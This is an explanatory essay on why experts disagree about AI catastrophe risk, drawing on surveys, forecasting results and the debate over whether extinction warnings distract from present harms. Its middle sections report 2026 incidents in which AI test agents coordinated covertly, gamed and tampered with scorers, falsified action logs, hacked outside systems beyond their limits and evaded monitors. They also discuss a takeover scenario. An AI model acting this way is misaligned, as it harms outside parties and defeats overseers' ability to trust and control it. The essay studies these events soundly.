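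Field also tested how well respondents knew the ideas behind the warnings. 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term. Respondents who were less familiar with these ideas were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

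The link is weak, however. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. A job in AI safety could produce both the knowledge and the worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

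Field randomly gave participants one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the texts had an effect. A short text is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds. The 2023 collaboration was a much stronger test, because its sceptics spent weeks reading and discussing the subject, and their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance may explain why some researchers dismiss the subject, but not why people who have studied it are sceptical.

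### Design and emergence

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the exact points on which arguments about AI differ. They used language models to analyse the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, and identified the "root" disagreements that produce the others.

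On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 25.7% were about what will happen, and only 11.1% were about values. Matters of fact made up 19.0%, although factual premises were 38.6% of what the guests said.

The disagreement between Yann LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go and many good AI systems can contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep changing themselves, and thinks a single failure could be irreversible. Koçak and colleagues summarise the wider debate as a question of design or emergence. Optimists see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, while pessimists think it will develop abilities and faults that nobody foresaw. This distinction resembles Field's division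 between tools and agents, though the two studies used very different methods.

People often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of conversations could miss them. Koçak and colleagues tried to allow for this by having the models also infer unstated premises. When they applied the method to arguments about AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were over values. This is some evidence that the method can detect a conflict of values, although the sample for that topic was small. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented.

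The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and most of the paired speakers never debated each other. The finding concerns optimists and pessimists about existential risk, so it doesn't cover the dispute between someone who wants to help today's victims first and someone who gives equal weight to people not yet born. Those two could agree on every forecast and still choose different priorities.

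If most of the dispute over existential risk is about causes and forecasts, research and events could narrow it. But Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about how AI works could become conflicts of identity once politicians and their supporters take sides.

### Selection, profession, money and peers

None of these studies fully explains why people started with different beliefs. One likely cause is that people choose their field partly because of what they already think. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine-learning researchers, 50 consider an AI catastrophe likely. If half of those 50 and 1% of the others move into AI safety, the safety field will have about 35 people, more than 70% of whom consider catastrophe likely. A survey of that field would appear to show a consensus of specialists, even though nobody had changed their mind. Selection may work in the opposite direction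 at AI companies when worried employees resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic.

Training in a field affects which evidence people notice. A superforecaster learns to ask how often similar things have happened before. A safety researcher spends years studying how an unprecedented system could fail, and a specialist in discrimination sees people whom faulty software has already harmed. Each may judge familiar evidence well but give too little weight to unfamiliar evidence. The sceptics were more punctual and answered more emails, so Rosenberg and colleagues also wondered whether personality played a part, but they had no proper measure of it.

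Accusations of financial interest are more common, and both Meta and its rivals could profit from the policies they favour. Safety researchers have interests too, because their funding and status depend partly on the danger being real. One commenter on the 2023 study added that safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, which is tempting to believe. The superforecasters had much less to lose by changing their minds. Interests may explain why a company promotes a particular argument, but they can't explain all of the disagreement, because people with little at stake also disagree.

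The evidence for the influence of peers is stronger. For sceptics, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether superforecasters would come to give extinction at least a 5% chance. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

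Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly a sensible use of information rather than conformity. If someone with good judgement changes their mind, they have probably seen something important. But people who trust only their own side may miss what the other side has learned. They may also count the same evidence several times, because five researchers who read the same papers and talk to one another do not make five independent judgements.

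A person can come to a belief for poor reasons and still be right, so the dispute has to be settled on its factual claims. These are the main questions on which the experts differ:

1. How soon will AI surpass people at almost everything, including physical work, and will the change be gradual enough for safeguards to keep up?
2. How often does training give AI systems goals that conflict with what people want?
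3. Can people detect and correct such goals, or switch the systems off, before the systems are able to resist?
4. Does AI help attackers more than defenders, and how much does it help someone with little laboratory experience to make a biological weapon?
5. Could a disaster involving AI kill everyone or do permanent damage, or would the survivors recover?
6. Could a small group use AI to take power permanently, and would ordinary people keep their political influence if the economy no longer needed their work?
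7. Will governments and companies respond to early accidents quickly enough to prevent larger ones?
8. How much harm is AI already doing, and does that harm make societies less able to deal with later threats?

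## Evidence on the points that divide experts

Events since 2022 have provided evidence on four of the questions that divide experts: how fast AI improves, whether AI systems act against their developers' intentions, whether such behaviour can become a disaster, and how well people respond to it.

### How fast is AI improving?

The 2022 tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues recorded what 169 superforecasters and specialists expected before ChatGPT existed. They answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and 38 of those questions now have known outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities they had given to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

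| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. How much this should raise trust in the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups would have 75% confidence in the experts after a single result that the experts had thought three times as likely, and more than 98% after four independent results with the probabilities in the table. But progress in language models led to all four results, so they are closer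 to one piece of evidence than to four.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts' readiness to expect rapid change helped their forecasts on AI but hurt those on climate. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts overestimated it by more. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

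The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse. Predicting a test score three years ahead may require different skills from judging whether humanity will survive the century.

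Later forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader replied that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so the advance was two problems.

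Forecasts varied widely around the median, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that when experts and superforecasters on its panel differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, as they had in 2022.

Forecasters have revised their views modestly. In April and May 2026 the panel again answered a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the groups roughly halved over those nine months. Eight weeks of discussion in the 2023 collaboration between sceptics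 and people worried about AI had narrowed disagreement much less, although its participants were arguing about catastrophe rather than importance.

The panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This definition is demanding, but the forecast is still far from Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which models when AI will automate programming, moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier.

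The fastest scenarios depend on AI automating AI research, so clear success at automating it would probably change some minds. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a survey of experts and superforecasters on what would make them expect AI progress to become three times as fast. If AI beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the median expert would give such an acceleration a 20.5% chance and the median superforecaster 18%. Success on day-long tasks would change their forecasts little, because many already expected it by 2027.

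Even very fast progress wouldn't settle the larger dispute. Some people expect AGI late because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it, not because they expect low scores. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gives Ege Erdil as an example. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe if AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics or reliably wrote faultless programs of more than 10,000 lines. Those sceptics already expected powerful AI by 2100 but doubted that it would turn against people.

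### Do AI systems act against their developers' intentions?

In 2023 the concerned participants argued that training could produce systems with harmful goals and that many different goals would lead a system to seek resources. The sceptics replied that nobody had shown this outside theory. Some added that deception takes a system effort and that people would catch it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the study's summary, notes that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would do more to change the sceptics' minds than theoretical arguments.

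The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is the most detailed demonstration so far. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the period from 7 to 13 July for the evaluator METR. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

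The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it or tamper with it. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the answer to any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the program to reject answers obtained by cheating. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment and joined anyway, though at least one refused.

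The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records they evaluated, all on a small scale. These entries were usually aimed at the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but people would have read the same records.

Anthropic's incidents were smaller and involved no cooperation between agents. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems after testers told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempts to conceal anything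 and no goals beyond the exercises.

One of Anthropic's experiments illustrates what the company means by biased reasoning. Researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence that the model had encountered during the incident. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility, but no less likely to continue. It always abandoned its original route only when the researchers stated outright that it had reached the real internet.

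### Misalignment or a badly designed test?

Heidy Khlaaf rejects the idea that OpenAI's models went rogue. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the attack. She thinks attributing intent to the models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its products are. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, likewise calls the attack more of a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would prefer accounts of it to read like an air crash report.

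The test provides evidence for this view. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A system that has learned to keep trying has few options besides cheating when it can't do a task honestly.

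Yet attacking an outside company did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier. The behavior more likely came from training than from what the test rewarded. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and that training had reinforced it. This roughly fits Christiano's argument that rewarding high scores teaches systems to game the grading.

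The two explanations are therefore compatible. The agents were misaligned in the ordinary sense that they pursued aims their developers did not intend, and better engineering would have stopped them. Anthropic accepts both points about its own incidents. Agents with different tasks also sought the same things, such as access, credentials and information, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. None of this shows that any system wanted to survive or gain power for its own sake.

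Further evidence could help show which explanation is right. If a faulty test was mainly to blame, such behaviour should become rare when tasks are solvable and agents can give up without a penalty. If the models have learned a more general habit, it should also appear in ordinary work. Evidence from ordinary work is fairly reassuring so far. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious as the four, though most of the records came from situations where a model could not have attacked anyone. For the concerned group in 2023, the most reassuring development would have been a theoretical solution to alignment that most experts accepted. It would have cut their median forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but they gave it only a 5% chance of happening by 2030.

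### Do these events meet the collaboration's criteria?

The question that most reduced disagreement in the 2023 collaboration had three written criteria, all of which the best models would have to meet in real conditions or a close simulation.

| Written criterion | Evidence from July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Make detailed, workable plans to copy themselves without direct human help | Agents recruited others that were already running and handed work to successors, but the main findings include no model copying itself | No |
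| Obtain the resources they need independently | Agents gained internet access, credentials and control of outside servers | Probably |
| Resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment | Agents rebuilt their message board after repairs had erased it, but OpenAI later stopped the test runs | No |

The events don't meet the full criteria, and METR has not concluded that they do. Wijk and colleagues were answering seven specific questions about how and why the agents behaved as they did, not testing the limits of what a model can do. The third criterion is also vague. It could mean running spare copies with several cloud providers, so that closing one account has little effect, or hiding inside a well-protected data centre, which is much harder.

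A less prominent question in the same study was whether a developer would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking on its own initiative. This does appear to have happened. Readers note in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* that OpenAI deactivated the model mainly responsible for the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it very probably cost more than $10 million.

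This was the sceptics' fourth most informative question for 2030, but the median sceptic expected the answer to be only 0.04% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. Someone who held that view in 2023 could accept everything METR found and still put the chance of catastrophe well below 1%.

### Could such behaviour become a disaster?

The attack showed that AI agents could break into a real company and stay there for days. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied some private data. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. In the worst case Anthropic reported, 15 systems installed the harmful package, probably all belonging to security firms that check new software. The site hosting the package removed it within an hour. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported deaths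 or physical damage.

Everything beyond that is inference. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) explains her impression that the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover. In her scenario, agents would first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, then draw in newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would hand over more of its work until the agents controlled how it developed AI. If governments and armed forces depended on the same AI systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power.

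The agents' access to OpenAI's cluster resembles the first of these steps, except that the agents made little effort to hide from people. Nobody has observed the later steps. Being halfway there, in Cotra's sense, also doesn't mean there is a 50% chance of takeover. If a takeover needs five more steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five is about 3%. If the first step happened, the chance would rise only to about 6%.

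The gap is even wider for extinction. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND thought an AI system would need four things to cause it, and the July attack demonstrated none of them. The agents depended throughout on computers that people owned, powered and could switch off.

*Why They Disagree* traces the dispute between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy to their different views on how AI develops and whether people can recover from its failures. The attack slightly supports LeCun's view, because OpenAI stopped the agents and repaired its systems. But Yampolskiy's warning concerns systems far more capable than these agents, and recovering from this attack is weak evidence that people could recover from a failure of those systems.

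In August, Cotra predicted that the best agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. If careful tests showed that they still couldn't, her account would look too pessimistic about timing. The sceptics' position would be much harder to defend if investigators found an operation that had escaped notice for months.

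In 2023, sceptics estimated how two AI disasters by 2030 would change their forecasts of existential catastrophe. The first disaster would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second would be about ten times as large. If both happened, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The sceptics put the chance of both happening at 0.2%.

### How well did people respond?

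Many sceptics expect people to notice early harms and prevent larger ones. Those more worried about AI fear that companies will miss the warnings or have too little time to act on them. The events of 2026 offer support for both views, because OpenAI noticed the problem late but then acted quickly.

An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month, a team at OpenAI saw the messages and forbidden internet access, but the people who handled the next incident didn't realise how significant these were. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected service, unknowingly erasing the message board, and restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, and 68 days after the first message, an alert at OpenAI prompted the investigation that identified the agents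 as responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had not known its own agents were carrying out the attack.

Within two days of that alert, OpenAI had linked the attack to its agents and announced its involvement. It quarantined the main model, delayed its most advanced training runs and expanded its monitoring. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days later. The company missed a fourth case, from January, in its first search and found it in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, came to light because the UK AI Security Institute reported it.

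The companies' first explanations also needed correcting. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. OpenAI later added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections like these are not a failure of public reporting, though silent ones would be. Such corrections are still a good reason to distrust confident accounts from the first week after an incident, whether alarming or reassuring. Cotra herself began METR's investigation expecting to find that the agents had attacked to steal answers.

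Outside scrutiny was limited. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They had so much material that they had to rely on AI for much of the analysis, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, the AI analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader wrote that this method would fail badly if the models were conspiring.

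Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish even this much detail. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over Hugging Face's trouble with closed models led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Governments and companies agreed on further commitments in the autumn.

It is too early to tell whether the repairs have worked. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. This drop looks like the learning from accidents that the economist Noah Smith expects. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they could behave better or worse in a real system.

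Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. Another monitor, which reads models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. The time a developer takes to notice the next serious incident would be useful evidence for both sides. If developers began catching such behaviour within hours, and outsiders were no longer finding cases the developers had missed, Christiano's worry about hidden faults would weaken.

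### Threats that this evidence cannot rank

Faster progress makes most AI threats more serious, so forecasting results alone can't show which is largest. The break-ins can't either. They strengthen the case for loss of control, but also the case for misuse, because a criminal could direct equally capable agents at a hospital. They are consistent with recent tests of hacking ability, but provide no evidence about whether AI could help a beginner make a pathogen, how much discrimination or fraud occurs, or whether citizens lose political influence as AI replaces their work.

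The evidence is least useful for judging the threat of concentrated power. Someone planning a coup needs AI that obeys, and the incidents of 2026 involved AI that did not. That might deter a careful plotter for now, but the deterrent would weaken as AI became more obedient. Estimating this threat would require different evidence, such as whether auditors can find a loyalty that an executive has secretly trained into a model, whether armies would buy such a model, and how many people at a company can use its strongest systems without others knowing.

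The Hugging Face attack bears on the last of these only indirectly. OpenAI had never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, and the public learned about the model because it misbehaved. An equally capable model that quietly did what a few executives wanted would have given outsiders no such reason to look.

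## Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

According to the distraction claim, warnings of an AI catastrophe draw people away from more urgent problems, such as fraud, discrimination and other harms that AI already causes. A warning could do this even if it were accurate. Critics made the claim often in 2023 and again in autumn 2026. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in Prospect that people who build regulations around "a future fantasy" give up on governing the technology they already have.

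Blake Richards and his three co-authors made the most careful case that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, in a 2023 essay in Noema. They think most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere but have overlooked the side effects. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also copy one another's choice of what to worry about, so a frightening subject can crowd out the rest. Rules written for superintelligence may also get in the way of other rules. Limits on releasing open models, for example, might help to contain a rogue system but make it harder to inspect AI or prevent monopolies. Richards and his co-authors would let research on extinction continue, but they object to making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the 2023 extinction statement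 proposed.

They also claim that putting existential risk first may hinder work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This is the weakest part of their case, because if attention is finite, an official who spends a year on deepfakes also has less time to work on loss of control. They could reply that work on present harms also makes catastrophe less likely, but that is a separate claim, and they would need evidence for it.

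The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci worries about a different omission. She gave a keynote to nearly 10,000 people at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, on 2 December 2025, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). Her abstract, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, argues that both doomers and optimists focus on AGI, while "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" could cause chaos much sooner. People treat the difficulty of some tasks as proof. A thoughtful application letter used to show that the applicant had made an effort, and a video used to show that something had happened. AI that makes both easy to produce destroys that proof, whether or not it ever matches human intelligence. According to Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, someone in the audience objected that the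 immediate risks she raised, such as chatbot addiction, were already well known. She replied that she rarely saw them discussed, and kept seeing "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

The general claim is too vague to test, but it contains four narrower ones. Warnings of catastrophe might reduce:

1. public concern about present harms;
2. media coverage of them;
3. the money and talent that go into reducing them;
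4. the laws and enforcement that deal with them.

### Do AI companies gain from talk of extinction?

Many critics add that the distraction benefits the AI industry. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports accusations that companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations, or that they invite regulation that would protect the market leaders. If every new model needed $10 million of safety tests, for instance, OpenAI could easily afford them, but a small start-up might close.

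If the charge is about motives, it fits some of the people involved poorly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. Gary Marcus accepts that many people at these companies believe what they say, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he objects to the effect of their warnings. He thinks a decade of these warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each one with billions more. That could happen even if everyone who gave a warning was honest.

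*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. The timing alone can't show that warnings of catastrophe attracted the money. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success could have attracted investors and frightened researchers at the same time. They add that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening lawmakers is risky for a company that wants to avoid regulation. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* likewise calls such warnings "hardly an obvious marketing strategy". Swoboda and colleagues are not neutral, because one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter seeking a pause in training the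 most powerful AI systems.

The distraction claim can also serve a company's interests. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, made it in November 2023, and one of the four people who wrote the Noema essay is a vice president at Google. A company might postpone regulation either by warning about distant dangers or by dismissing them. But knowing who gains from these arguments doesn't show whether the warnings have distracted anyone from present harms.

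### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

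Each experiment had four main groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. They realised that this "capability" question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

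The existential headlines did frighten people. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on the ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group, were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
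| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and some differences will look large by chance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the first result in the table, an increase, is statistically significant.

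The drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed that standard, and it is the study's best evidence for the distraction claim. After reading about extinction, people may have thought biased decisions or job losses less serious by comparison. But the same drop did not appear in the larger third experiment, where the result (unadjusted p = 0.45) is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small drop therefore remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

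Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange if they took extinction literally. Perhaps they found extinction too abstract to compare with losing a job.

The experiments measured what individuals thought straight after reading five headlines. They can't show the effect of months of alarming news, and the results may not apply to people who choose their own news. More importantly, a participant can rate both extinction and discrimination 10 out of 10, but a newspaper has only one lead story and a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

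Autumn 2026 provided a harsher test, because the warnings reached far more people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. In a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post after the warnings, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, these shares of Americans saw a high risk from AI's growth:

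| Possible consequence | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humanity becomes extinct | 33% |

Other polls found a similar order. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in mid-September, Americans worried more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI acting alone. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but they worried much more about people misusing AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans fear what AI might do to politics or the economy more than climate change.

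None of these polls followed the same people from August to October, so they could have missed a modest fall in concern about present harms. But they show that most people still worried about those harms when warnings of extinction were most prominent. Given this and the experiments, the first claim is probably false.

### Media coverage

News coverage before 2025 gives little support to the idea that extinction dominated the subject. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the extinction statement. One article could cover several subjects:

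| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Society, including jobs, the economy and political deception | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Mental health, overreliance and loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environment | 1.9% |

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13% of all articles, nearly twice as often as existential risk.

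These figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort the articles, and in a test sample it put about 15% of the harms in a clearly wrong category. Paywalls and missing pages also kept them from retrieving most of the articles they had selected. But even if the true share for existential risk were twice the reported figure, it would still be less than half the share for law and rights. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that journalists emphasise tangible harms, such as misinformation, more than academic papers on AI risk do.

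But a low share of articles doesn't rule out distraction. Allaham and colleagues didn't measure how prominent each article was or how many people read it. They also give a single figure for almost three years, so readers can't tell from it whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose.

An analysis from late 2023, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely, addressed that question using Google search data from January 2022 onwards. It estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 other subjects, including present harms and the people and organisations that campaign against them. It controlled for searches for AI as a whole to separate this effect from general excitement about AI.

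Ten of the 14 subjects showed no clear effect. Interest in existential risk appeared to reduce searches for copyright and AI ethics, but to increase searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The estimated fall in copyright searches was 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk, a modest change that would move an average week to about the 38th percentile. Searches for copyright still rose overall after the warnings of spring 2023.

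This method works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. A major copyright lawsuit, for example, could increase copyright searches in a week when few people were thinking about extinction. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about catastrophe, called the evidence weak. It does count against a large, general loss of attention. Several prominent critics of present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the 2023 warnings than before.

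No comparable count exists for September 2026. Some writers used the alarm to raise present harms. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), for example, objects to the use of unreliable AI in war and health care. Such articles may have found more readers because so many people were talking about AI, but they also had to devote some of their space to answering a claim about extinction.

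Bender complains in Prospect about whom journalists treat as experts. She says they believe people from the industry, whether enthusiastic or frightened, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". An interviewer who spends ten minutes asking Coxon about extinction can't spend those ten minutes interviewing a woman rejected by a biased hiring program. For a few weeks in September, warnings of extinction probably displaced some coverage of present harms. But over the longer period that researchers have measured, present harms received far more coverage than extinction.

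### Money and talent

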